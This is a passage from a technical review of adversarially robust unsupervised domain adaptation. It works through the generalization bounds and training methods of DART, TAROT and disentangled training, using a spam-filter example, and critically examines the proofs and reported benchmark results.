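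If each update does not increase the loss on the examples just generated, a_t is at most the robust loss of h_{t−1}. Linking these inequalities gives, for every step t,

robust loss of h_T ≤ a_t + s_t + s_{t+1} + … + s_T.

Averaging over all T steps gives the simplest form of the theorem:

robust loss of h_T ≤ (1/T) Σ a_t + (1/T) Σ t · s_t.

The limit s_t grows with the Wasserstein distance between the altered distributions before and after the update. Like the bounds of Li and colleagues, this bound requires the loss to change gradually with the input. It contains no ideal classifier or unknown joint error, because the altered examples keep their known labels and the bound compares each network only with its predecessor.

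Zhang, Guo and colleagues use the theorem to justify small perturbations early in training, which keep successive altered distributions close together. The theorem supports this only weakly, because a shift at step t has weight t, so early shifts count least. The general theorem also allows other weights, and the bound is smallest when all the weight is on the last step. It is then a_T + s_T, which does not include earlier shifts. In experiments on image datasets with a few common classes and many rare ones, increasing the perturbation more gradually raised robust accuracy up to a point, but an even more gradual increase lowered it.

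### A new domain and an attacker

When the attacked inputs also come from a new domain, their labels are no longer available. Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024), in *DART*, bound the robust target error of a learner that has labelled clean source examples and unlabelled clean target inputs. Let S and T be samples of n examples from the two domains, and let T̃ be any version of T in which the attacker has replaced each input x by a member of B(x) and kept its true label. Their Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

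ε_T^rob(h) ≤ ε̂_S(h) + sup over T̃ of [ d̂_{HΔH}(S, T̃) + 2 λ̂(S, T̃) ] + sampling term.

Here λ̂(S, T̃) is the joint error on the two samples. The sampling term is of order

√( (max{VC, AVC} · ln n + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where VC is the VC dimension of H and AVC is its adversarial version, which measures how rich the class is when an attacker may alter each input.

The proof extends the four lines behind Theorem 2:

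- The robust target error equals the largest error of h on any distribution that the attacker can produce from the target.
- The triangle inequality splits this into the largest error of h* and the largest disagreement between h and h*, each over those distributions.
- Half a divergence moves the disagreement to the source, where a second triangle inequality splits it into the source errors of h and h*.
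- The errors of h* form the joint error, which gives ε_S(h) + sup λ + ½ sup d_{HΔH}.
- Samples replace the distributions, at the cost of the sampling term, and the two suprema become one.

The last step doubles the λ and d_{HΔH} terms of Theorem 2. For non-negative a and b, sup a and sup b are each at most sup (a + b), so their sum is at most 2 sup (a + b). Setting a = λ and b = ½ d_{HΔH} gives 2λ + d_{HΔH}.

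The fourth step has a gap. The proof defines h* as the ideal joint hypothesis for the unaltered target, but sup λ allows a different ideal classifier for each altered version, so the source and robust target errors of one fixed classifier can add up to more than sup λ. In the full five-score example, where the new user's mail is the target, h_4 is one of the two ideal joint hypotheses. If the attacker can again move scores by one point, h_4 has a robust target error of 0.5. Adding its source error of 0.2 gives 0.7, while sup λ, the worst-case joint error, is only 0.3.

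A shorter argument avoids the gap and gives better constants. Let T̃_h be the altered sample on which h makes the most mistakes. Theorem 2 without its sampling term holds for any two distributions, including two samples, so

error of h on T̃_h ≤ ε̂_S(h) + ½ d̂_{HΔH}(S, T̃_h) + λ̂(S, T̃_h).

The left side is the robust error on the target sample, which differs from the true robust error by at most a sampling term. Taking the supremum over T̃ on the right then proves the theorem with ½ d̂_{HΔH} + λ̂ in the bracket. So the theorem is true, but these terms are twice as large in it as necessary.

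The next table applies each version to h_3, with exact probabilities and no sampling terms. The source error of h_3 is 0. Its target error is 0.2 without an attacker and 0.3 with one.

| Target used in the bound for h_3 | Divergence term | Joint error term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered mail | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Mail aimed at h_3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Worst case over all altered mail | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
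| The same, with the constants of Theorem 3.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The attack that maximizes the bound differs from the one that maximizes the filter's error. The divergence term reaches 0.7 when the attacker moves all mail with scores 3 and 5 to score 4, so that score 4 accounts for 80% of target mail but only 10% of source mail. Moving spam from 5 to 4 increases the divergence, but h_3 still classifies it as spam.

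The worst-case joint error is at least as large as the ordinary one if the attacker may leave inputs unchanged. It becomes large when the attacker can make inputs with different labels identical. In a neural network, the attacker may be able to do this to the features even when it cannot do it to the images. Changes too small for a person to notice may give an image of a cat and an image of a dog the same features. Wang and colleagues therefore doubt that learners can assume a small joint error, as most work on ordinary adaptation does. They try to reduce it by choosing suitable features.

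### From the theorem to a training method

Minimising the bound directly would require training a separate ideal classifier for every set of features. Wang and colleagues replace the ideal classifier by the current model h, whose combined error cannot be smaller, and the bound becomes

ε_T^rob(h) ≤ 3 ε̂_S(h) + sup over T̃ of [ d̂_{HΔH}(S, T̃) + 2 ε̂_T̃(h) ] + sampling term.

This inequality is valid but provides very little information. The largest value of ε̂_T̃(h) is the robust error of h on the target sample, so the right side contains twice the quantity being bounded. The same thing happens in the triangle inequality when a classifier serves as its own reference. The expression still makes sense as a training objective, because minimizing it favors a low robust target error, but the learner cannot compute that error without target labels.

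The second replacement supplies the missing labels. DART (Divergence Aware adveRsarial Training) uses pseudo-labels ŷ from a model that begins as an ordinary domain-adversarial network. It trains the features R and the classifier h by solving

min over R and h of L(S) + sup over T̃ of [ w₁ Ω(S, T̃) + w₂ L(T̃, ŷ) ].

Here L is the average training loss, Ω is an estimate of the distance between the domains, usually from a domain classifier, and w₁ and w₂ are adjustable weights. At each training step, PGD searches for altered target images that the model classifies differently from their pseudo-labels and that are easy to tell apart from source images. The target distribution therefore changes during training here too. Two variants also alter the source images.

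| Step | Does the result still bound the robust target error? |
|---|---|
| Replace the ideal classifier by the current model | Yes, but the bound contains twice that error |
| Replace true target labels by pseudo-labels | Only if it adds twice the error rate of the pseudo-labels |
| Replace the divergence by the result of a trained domain classifier | No, because the estimate can be too low |
| Replace the supremum by a PGD search | No, because the search can miss the worst alterations |
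| Replace the constants by adjustable weights | No, unless the weights are large enough |

The correction for pseudo-labels follows from another triangle inequality. If h mislabels some version of x, then either h disagrees with the pseudo-label on that version or the pseudo-label of x is wrong. DART omits this correction, which would add 0.4 to the bound if 20% of pseudo-labels were wrong. Later work uses a fixed classifier for clean target inputs as the reference from the start.

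### Tests on 46 pairs of domains

Wang and colleagues tested DART on DomainRobust, a benchmark they built from existing image collections. It has 20 source-target pairs of digit collections, 12 pairs from OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles), 12 from PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and 2 from VisDA (computer-generated and real images). They trained 29,700 models. In the main tests, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit on CIFAR-10.

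The table shows average accuracy on the target under AutoAttack. ARTUDA combines a domain-adversarial network with TRADES. SRoUDA alternates between adversarial training on pseudo-labelled target images and improving the pseudo-labels. In this comparison, SRoUDA ran without its own data augmentation so that all methods used the same images.

| Method | Digits | OfficeHome | PACS | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
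| Domain-adversarial network, no defence | 53.4% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training on the source | 61.7% | 29.9% | 47.0% | 28.5% |
| ARTUDA | 70.3% | 37.1% | 58.1% | 46.2% |
| SRoUDA | 68.8% | 38.7% | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Adversarial training on pseudo-labelled target images | 68.6% | 39.8% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| TRADES on pseudo-labelled target images | 69.4% | 40.6% | 71.1% | 69.1% |
| DART, clean source images | 74.4% | 39.6% | 72.6% | 71.3% |

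Ordinary adaptation gives almost no protection against adversarial attacks outside the digit collections, and robustness learned on the source transfers only partly to the target. On VisDA, the largest improvement comes from a simple method, adversarial training on pseudo-labelled target images, and DART adds only 1.7 points on average. Both methods reach 57.5% in the transfer from computer-generated to real images. In the opposite direction, DART reaches 85.1% and the simpler method 81.7%.

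On OfficeHome, DART with clean source images did slightly worse than both simple methods, but the variant that also attacks the source images reached 41.6%. Some version of DART ranked first under AutoAttack on 35 of the 46 pairs, though having three versions gave DART more chances to rank first than any single competitor had.

For three of the pairs, Wang and colleagues removed parts of DART one at a time. They also gave the two simple methods the same pseudo-labels as DART, which improves its pseudo-labels during training. In the main comparison, the simple methods had kept their original pseudo-labels.

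| Accuracy under AutoAttack | SVHN to MNIST | Synthetic digits to MNIST-M | Photographs to sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART, clean source images | 98.2% | 66.5% | 79.5% |
| Without the domain distance | 90.8% | 44.8% | 76.1% |
| Without the loss on pseudo-labelled target images | 81.2% | 53.3% | 60.6% |
| With fixed pseudo-labels | 85.1% | 55.5% | 75.4% |
| With pseudo-labels from the current model | 95.9% | 63.4% | 67.9% |
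| Adversarial training with DART's pseudo-labels | 90.2% | 58.4% | 75.9% |
| TRADES with DART's pseudo-labels | 96.6% | 63.1% | 76.1% |

Every removal lowered accuracy, but much of DART's advantage came from its pseudo-labels. From SVHN to MNIST, TRADES reached 84.7% with its original pseudo-labels, 13.5 points below DART. With DART's pseudo-labels, the gap fell to 1.6 points. For the other two pairs, it shrank from 8.5 to 3.4 points and from 4.6 to 3.4.

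The domain distance is the part of DART that comes most directly from the theorem, but its contribution is hard to measure. In the transfer from synthetic digits to MNIST-M, removing it lowered accuracy by 21.7 points, to 44.8%. Adversarial training on the same pseudo-labels without any source images reached 58.4%. Part of the drop may therefore reflect harm from the source images when nothing aligns them with the target.

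The tests also show no advantage for the distance in the theorem. In the transfer from photographs to sketches, with attacked source images, DART reached 77.7% with a domain classifier, 76.6% with maximum mean discrepancy and 80.3% with a penalty on differences in covariance.

At the larger limit of 8/255, Wang and colleagues tested seven pairs under PGD alone. DART did best on five and was slightly behind in the transfers from SVHN to synthetic digits and from photographs to paintings, where its accuracy was only 28.1%.

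All these figures depend on labelled target data. Wang and colleagues set aside 20% of each target collection (10% for VisDA) as a labelled validation set, and used it to choose each method's settings and decide when to stop training. For DART, they also used it to decide when to replace the model that supplies the pseudo-labels. For MNIST, this is about 12,800 labelled images, far more than the 100 labelled reviews that Ajakan and colleagues used to tune their network in 2014. Wang and colleagues describe results from this kind of tuning as an upper limit on what the methods could achieve without target labels. They included no method that trains directly on the validation labels, so the tests do not show whether DART uses those labels better than ordinary supervised training would.

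## An ideal target classifier as the reference in robust bounds, 2025 to 2026

The bound of Wang and colleagues depends on an ideal classifier for the worst altered version of the target. Two papers from 2025 take a simpler approach and compare the model's predictions on altered inputs with a second classifier's predictions on the original inputs.

### A reference for clean inputs only

For any classifier g, define the *robust disagreement* of h with g as

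ε_T^rob(h, g) = Pr_{x∼D_T} [ h(z) ≠ g(x) for some z in B(x) ].

The order matters here, because the attacker can alter the input of h but not that of g. The bound is then

ε_T^rob(h) ≤ ε_T^rob(h, g) + ε_T(g).

This is Proposition 2 in the TAROT paper by Yang and colleagues. It holds because if h mislabels some version z in B(x), then either h(z) differs from g(x) or g mislabels x. The same reasoning justifies the correction for wrong pseudo-labels that Wang and colleagues' training method left out.

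The argument holds however g is chosen, even if g lies outside H or is easy to attack. Choosing the ideal target classifier h_T* as g only minimizes the last term over the classifiers in H.

The same reasoning also bounds the robust disagreement from above. If h(z) differs from g(x), at least one of them is wrong, so the robust disagreement is at most ε_T^rob(h) + ε_T(g). The disagreement, which can be measured without labels, therefore differs from the true robust error by at most ε_T(g), so the classifier in H with the smallest robust disagreement has a robust error at most 2ε_T(g) above the lowest in H. If the reference g mislabels 5% of clean target inputs, this gap is at most 10 percentage points. In practice there are further losses, because samples are finite and a search over B(x) can miss the worst alteration.

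### The best reference can be a poor filter

In the five-score example, the new user calls a message spam if it scores 4 or more, and the attacker can move any score by one point. The table gives each filter's errors on the new user's mail and the bounds from two references.

| Filter | Clean target error | Robust target error | Bound with reference h_4 | Robust disagreement with h_3 | Bound with reference h_3 |
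|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| h_2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| h_3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| h_4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| h_5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| h_6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

h_4 is the ideal target classifier and makes no mistakes on clean mail. Under attack it fails on half of the mail, because the attacker can raise legitimate messages from 3 to 4 and lower spam from 4 to 3. h_3 is wrong on 20% of clean mail but on only 30% of attacked mail, the lowest robust error of the six.

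With h_4 as the reference, the bound for every filter equals its robust error, and a learner that minimises the bound chooses h_3. The reference doesn't have to be robust. h_4 labels clean mail perfectly, but it would be a bad filter to deploy against an attacker.

A learner without target labels would not know to use h_4 as the reference. From source labels alone, it would pick h_3, which is perfect on the old users' mail. With h_3 as the reference, the bound for h_3 itself rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and h_1 and h_2 have the smallest robust disagreement. Their robust error is 0.4, so the learner ends up with a worse filter because its reference is imperfect. The loss of 0.1 is within the limit of 2 × 0.2.

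### TAROT's bound

The target error of the reference is still unknown. To limit it, Yang and colleagues return to the ideal joint hypothesis h* and extend the margin disparity discrepancy, the 2019 distance that fixes one trained classifier, to altered target inputs. With ordinary 0-or-1 errors, their argument has three steps:

- The core inequality with h* as the reference gives ε_T^rob(h) ≤ ε_T^rob(h, h*) + ε_T(h*).
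- The robust disagreement on the target exceeds the ordinary disagreement on the source by at most a supremum over all candidates h′ for h*.
- A triangle inequality on the source splits ε_S(h, h*) into ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Together these steps give

ε_T^rob(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + sup_{h′∈H} [ ε_T^rob(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′) ] + λ.

The published version uses margin losses but has the same structure. Both the source error and λ are measured on clean inputs. Wang and colleagues' theorem instead uses the joint error for the worst altered target.

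For h_3 in the example, the new bound is 0 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The 0.5 is the supremum, and it comes from h_6, which has a robust disagreement of 0.9 with h_3 on the target and an ordinary disagreement of 0.4 on the source. The bound of 0.7 is closer to the true value of 0.3 than the 1.0 from Wang and colleagues' approach with the best constants.

The middle term now measures how unstable h is under attack, as well as the distance between the domains. Since h′ can be h itself, the supremum is at least ε_T^rob(h, h), the probability that an attacker can change h's answer. This probability is 0.3 for h_3, so the term would stay positive even if the two domains were identical.

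The finite-sample version of the bound adds another term, 2rL/ρ. Here r is the largest permitted change to a pixel, ρ is the margin, and L is a *local Lipschitz constant*, the fastest rate at which the scores of h change within the permitted range. More data does not shrink this term, which appears because the proof switches from altered inputs to clean ones when it replaces distributions with samples.

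Measured values of L are large. In the transfer from art to photographs of everyday objects, Yang and colleagues found an average L of about 6,650 after ordinary training and 1,015 after adversarial training. With r = 8/255 and pixel values between 0 and 1, the lower figure makes the term about 64/ρ, so the bound is above 1 unless the margin ρ exceeds 64. The theorem uses the largest L over all target inputs, which is at least as large as the average.

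### How TAROT trains

TAROT, short for Transfer Adversarially Robust Training, begins with an ordinary adapted model that labels the target images. This teacher stays fixed. A second network then learns from three losses:

- its error on clean, labelled source images
- a version of the robust discrepancy, computed with an auxiliary classifier
- its error on altered target images, with the teacher's answers on the originals as labels.

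The third loss is the robust disagreement from the core inequality. Yang and colleagues also justify it as a way to lower the local Lipschitz constant. The method attacks only target images, and the second loss reuses the altered images made for the third.

In the theorem's bound, the attacker alters the main classifier's input, and the auxiliary classifier labels the clean image. The second loss reverses these roles, so the auxiliary classifier receives the altered image and the main classifier labels the clean one. Because robust disagreement depends on the order of its arguments, the discrepancy that training reduces is related to the one in the theorem but does not estimate it.

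The second network's initialisation matters more than any of these losses. Yang and colleagues initialise it with features from a network already adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. On three Office-Home transfers with pixel changes of up to 16/255, TAROT reached 41.7% accuracy under AutoAttack with these features and 0.8% without them. Training on the teacher's labels alone reached 39.5% with the features and 0.05% without them.

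### TAROT against plain pseudo-labelling

Training on the teacher's labels alone is the natural comparison, since it minimises the robust disagreement without aligning the domains. The teacher was an MDD model, and both methods started from the same robust features. The table gives average target accuracy under AutoAttack. Office-31 contains office objects in product pictures, webcam images and camera photographs, and DomainNet has 345 classes of objects in several styles.

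| Collection and largest pixel change | Pseudo-labelling | TAROT |
|---|---|---|
| Office-31, 16/255 | 82.95% | 83.27% |
| Office-Home, 16/255 | 44.38% | 46.80% |
| VisDA, 8/255 | 37.83% | 37.77% |
| DomainNet, 4/255 | 19.6% | 22.2% |

On Office-31, TAROT did better on three of the six transfers, worse on two and tied on one, so the difference there is too small to mean much. On Office-Home, it did better on all twelve. At 8/255, its lead on Office-Home shrank to 0.6 points.

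Some printed averages are wrong. TAROT's six Office-31 scores at 8/255 average 88.8%, not the printed 90.04%, so its lead over pseudo-labelling is 0.4 points rather than 1.7. For the older method SRoUDA, the printed Office-Home average at 16/255 is 33.42%, which is actually its score on a single transfer. Its twelve scores average 42.5%, only two points below pseudo-labelling.

TAROT's gains over pseudo-labelling were larger on domains other than the target. After training on each Office-Home transfer at 8/255, Yang and colleagues also attacked the network on the source images and on the two styles not used in training. TAROT's accuracy was about 42 points higher on the source and 3.5 points higher on the unseen styles, where it was more accurate in 22 of 24 comparisons.

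The source result is unsurprising, because TAROT trains on source labels and the comparison method stops using them once the teacher is finished. Yang and colleagues offer a partial explanation in the form of a bound on robust source error that contains the discrepancy, λ and the Lipschitz term. But the source margin loss and the Lipschitz term are enough to bound that error by themselves, so the result does not explain how attacks on target images improve robustness on source images. The results on unseen styles are better evidence for features that work across domains, but the tests included no version of pseudo-labelling that added the labelled source images, so those images may explain the results instead of the discrepancy.

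One experiment supports using clean source error. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with robust source error, which takes more computation and gives a looser bound, accuracy on Office-Home fell from 46.8% to 44.2%.

### The entanglement argument

Six months after TAROT, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, built their theory around the ideal target classifier. They started from the finding that adding adversarial training to existing adaptation methods improved robustness somewhat but sharply reduced accuracy on clean target images. With CDAN on Office-31, clean accuracy fell from 88.2% to 69.9% with one form of adversarial training and to 78.8% with a form based on TRADES.

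They explain this with a bound on the sum of robust and clean target error:

ε_T^rob(h) + ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T^rob(h, h) + 2ε_T(h).

This is the core inequality with h as its own reference and ε_T(h) added to both sides. The first term on the right falls when the network gives the same prediction for the clean and altered versions of an image, and the second falls when it labels clean images correctly. Both terms depend on the network's predictions for clean images, so training for consistency can make those predictions worse. Huang and colleagues call this conflict *entanglement* and describe it as "irreconcilable".

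Without target labels, a strong consistency loss can push a network towards giving every message the same answer. A filter that flags every message and one that flags none both have ε_T^rob(h, h) = 0, because no attack changes their answers. But they still make errors. In the example, these filters are h_1 and h_6, whose robust and clean errors add up to 0.8 and 1.2, respectively.

"Irreconcilable" is too strong, however, because sharing a variable does not prevent a learner from making both terms small. If some classifier in H labels every version of every target input correctly, both terms are zero for it.

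### Huang and colleagues' theorem

Their remedy is to compare both kinds of answers with a classifier that training cannot change. They choose the ideal target classifier h_T* and apply the triangle inequality twice, once to altered inputs and once to clean ones. Theorem 1 adds the results:

ε_T^rob(h) + ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T^rob(h, h_T*) + ε_T(h, h_T*) + 2ε_T(h_T*).

Huang and colleagues call the first term on the right *attack defence*, the second *benign maintenance* and the third the *ideal classifier* term. They state the theorem for a fixed distribution of altered inputs, but the argument also covers the worst alteration in B(x).

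A bound on robust error alone does not need the benign maintenance term, which is included to preserve clean accuracy. If the attacker may leave an input unchanged, the attack defence term is at least as large as the benign maintenance term, and the core inequality needs only one copy of ε_T(h_T*).

The trade-off between the two goals remains in the theorem. With h_4 as h_T* in the five-score example, h_3 has 0.3 for attack defence and 0.2 for benign maintenance, while h_4 has 0.5 and 0. Both total 0.5, and no filter brings both terms to zero. The fixed reference removes the incentive to give every input the same answer, because h_1 now has a total of 0.8 and h_6 has 1.2.

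In February 2024, Wang and colleagues published a generalisation bound for robust domain adaptation, with a training method derived from it. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe their 2025 paper as the first theoretically grounded work on robust domain adaptation algorithms, and Huang and colleagues, also in 2025, claim the first paradigm with a generalisation bound.

Yang and colleagues had also already stated the core inequality in Huang and colleagues' theorem, for any reference. They discussed using the classifier with the smallest target error as the reference, but suggested a fixed, non-robust adapted model instead. Huang and colleagues' own contributions are the separate term for clean accuracy and the training procedure that goes with it.

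### The stand-in and the unknown joint error

Nobody can find h_T* without target labels, so Huang and colleagues train an ordinary adapted model, freeze it and use it as h_T*. They note that the frozen model only approximates the ideal one and argue that it is accurate enough on clean target images. The bound remains valid because it holds for any reference, but its last term is now twice the frozen model's clean target error.

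To argue that this error is small, they cite Theorem 2 of Ben-David and colleagues. For a frozen model g in H, combining that theorem with the core inequality gives

ε_T^rob(h) ≤ ε_T^rob(h, g) + ε_S(g) + ½ d_{HΔH}(D_S, D_T) + λ.

Huang and colleagues' theorem also includes the unknown joint error λ, and counts it twice. Like most earlier work, they consider it "sufficiently small". The true h_T* would not need the divergence term, because its target error cannot exceed that of h* and is therefore at most λ, but the target error of a stand-in for h_T* may exceed λ.

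In the example, Theorem 2 gives an upper bound of 0.6 on the clean target error of h_3. If h_3 is both the stand-in and the filter under evaluation, the bound on its robust error is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. Replacing 0.6 with h_3's actual clean target error of 0.2 would lower this bound to 0.5. The actual robust error is 0.3.

The failure could be larger in the 2019 counterexample with reversed labels, where the adapted model is wrong on every target input. A student that reproduces its answers on every altered input would have a robust disagreement of 0 and a robust error of 1, because the attacker could not change the student's answers and all of them would be wrong.

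### A frozen teacher and a robust student

Huang and colleagues named their method Disentangled Adversarial Robustness Training. Wang and colleagues' method is also abbreviated DART, so this section calls Huang and colleagues' method *disentangled training*. The frozen model acts as a teacher, and a student with the same architecture learns to reproduce its outputs, a technique known as *distillation*.

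One loss, for attack defence, trains the student so that its prediction on an altered version of each target image matches the teacher's prediction on the original. A second loss, for benign maintenance, compares the two networks' predictions and internal features on the original image. When comparing predictions, the method gives less weight to images on which the teacher is unsure. The student does not use the labelled source images.

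The table gives average accuracy on Office-31 with CDAN as the teacher. I-FGSM is a repeated version of the fast gradient sign attack.

| Method | Clean | I-FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAN alone | 88.2% | 34.7% | 35.7% | 12.5% |
| CDAN with adversarial training | 69.9% | 59.1% | 66.3% | 25.8% |
| CDAN with TRADES | 78.8% | 63.9% | 64.7% | 32.8% |
| CDAN with disentangled training | 88.0% | 87.4% | 86.7% | 84.9% |

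The student kept nearly all of the teacher's clean accuracy, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.5% to 84.9%. On Office-Home it rose from 18.5% to 63.4%. The teacher resembles h_4 in the example because its answers on clean inputs are useful for training, but it fails under attack.

Removing parts of the method on two Office-31 transfers showed that the losses support each other. The complete version had 82.7% clean and 82.0% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy fell to 34.7% without the attack-defence loss and to 54.3% without the benign-maintenance loss, even though the latter uses no altered images. Removing only the comparison of features, which has no counterpart in the theorem, reduced robust accuracy to 65.5%. Oddly, a student trained only to copy the teacher on clean images had 78.9% clean accuracy, about four points below the teacher's.

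These experiments do not isolate the effect of freezing the reference, because the competing methods also lacked feature matching and confidence weights. Huang and colleagues also did not test plain adversarial training on the frozen model's labels. Wang and colleagues' removal tests compare the two choices more directly, and in them fixed pseudo-labels did better than labels from the current model on one pair of domains and worse on two. A fixed reference can't drift towards useless answers, but it also keeps its original mistakes. The core inequality permits either choice, and replacing the reference helps whenever the new one has a lower clean error.

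### Teachers trained on the true labels

To examine the role of h_T*, Huang and colleagues also trained a teacher on the true target labels of Office-31. With this teacher, the student's clean accuracy reached 100% and its robustness improved. With ordinary adapted teachers, the student's clean accuracy stayed just below the teacher's. With CDAN, for example, the student reached 88.0% and the teacher 88.2%.

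This fits the theorem, in which the reference's clean error limits what the bound can guarantee. However, the 100% figure means little as an accuracy, because the researchers tested the student on images whose labels the teacher had learned.

Another experiment tested how pseudo-labels affect only the altered images that attacks produce during training. On Office-Home, average robust accuracy was 66.6% when the attacks used pseudo-labels and 66.8% when they used true labels. This small difference doesn't show that wrong pseudo-labels hardly matter, because the student learned from the teacher's answers in both cases and mistakes in those answers had the same effect.

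### Problems with the robust scores

In some of Huang and colleagues' results, the student's reported accuracy is higher under attack than on clean images. On Office-Home transfers from art, it classified 66.2% of product images correctly when clean and 67.2% under AutoAttack, and 71.8% and 72.1% of real-world photographs. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy when the attacker may leave an image unchanged, and a standard AutoAttack run counts an image as robust only if the network classifies the original correctly. These results therefore point to a problem with the attack or with how the researchers counted its successes. Yang and colleagues' tables also contain one such result, for an older method, with a difference of 0.12 points.

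Other figures suggest that the attacks were weak. Huang and colleagues set the largest pixel change to 0.1, which is about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. An undefended network should almost always fail at that size, yet undefended CDAN still classified 18.5% of Office-Home images correctly under AutoAttack. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an undefended domain-adversarial network classified only 0.4% of Office-Home images correctly with changes of just 2/255. Yang and colleagues report 0% accuracy for undefended MDD at 16/255. A different scale for the pixel values could account for part of the gap.

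Another possibility is that Huang and colleagues aimed the test attacks at the frozen teacher instead of the student. They define the altered images in terms of "the UDA classifier", which in their method is the teacher, and their description of the tests does not make clear which network they attacked. If they attacked the teacher, the student's scores would be too high, because it faced attacks designed for another network.

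They also used all target images for both training and testing. The student never received the true labels, but it learned to resist attacks on the same images it was later tested on. Yang and colleagues probably also trained and tested on all target images. Their scores on the camera photographs in Office-31 correspond to whole numbers of images out of 498, the size of the full collection.

Wang and colleagues kept separate test images, and their method's accuracy fell much more under attack than TAROT's. On Office-Home, their method with clean source images fell from 56.4% on clean images to 39.6% under AutoAttack at 2/255. TAROT fell only from 69.2% to 63.8% at 8/255, a perturbation limit four times as large. TAROT's robust starting features may explain some of the difference, but a fair comparison would need new target images.

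### Different scores for the same methods

The two 2025 papers report very different results for older methods in their main tables. The next table gives average accuracy on Office-31 under AutoAttack. The RFA method keeps a network's features close to those of a robust pretrained network.

| Method | TAROT tests, 16/255 | TAROT tests, 8/255 | Disentangled-training tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTUDA | 24.2% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
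| RFA | 9.3% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| SRoUDA | 44.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 83.0% | 88.4% | Not included |
| TAROT | 83.3% | 88.8% | Not included |
| Disentangled training | Not included | Not included | 84.9% |

The first two columns differ because the attacks differ in size. The last two columns agree, as do the same two papers' figures for the individual transfers and for Office-Home. Both papers misreport SRoUDA's Office-Home average as 60.1% on clean images and 54.7% under attack, which are its scores on the transfer from clip art to art. Its averages over the twelve transfers are 66.8% and 61.3%.

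So Huang and colleagues' figures for these methods almost certainly come from the TAROT paper, which they do not cite, or from a source common to both. The figures were therefore measured under attacks of 8/255, while the stated limit for disentangled training, the new method, is 0.1. The comparison also lacks the two strongest rows of the earlier table, pseudo-labelling and TAROT. Both score higher than disentangled training on Office-31. On Office-Home, disentangled training scores 63.4%, between pseudo-labelling at 63.1% and TAROT at 63.8%. These numbers can't establish a ranking because the teachers and attack settings differ, but they provide no evidence that disentangled training is better than adversarial training on a fixed model's labels.

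Clean and robust accuracy were nearly equal on the smaller collections, but on DomainNet, which was harder, disentangled training's average accuracy over twenty transfers dropped from 38.1% to 18.0% under AutoAttack. SRoUDA averaged 18.8% and did better than disentangled training on nine of the twenty.

### Less reliance on pseudo-labels

Work in 2026 has continued to look for better labels or ways to need fewer of them. In *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Desale, Mishra and Sinha (2026) identify noisy pseudo-labels as a main obstacle, because an adapted model's mistakes carry over into adversarial training. They start from the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. They first train a linear classifier and part of the encoder on clean and altered source images, which have true labels, and then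 use reinforcement learning.

Desale and colleagues report average improvements of 10.2% in clean accuracy and 15.8% in robustness over earlier methods on three datasets. Training on source labels keeps a teacher's mistakes out of the first stage, but the network then learns to resist attacks on source images. Its robust error on the target again depends on how similar the two domains are.
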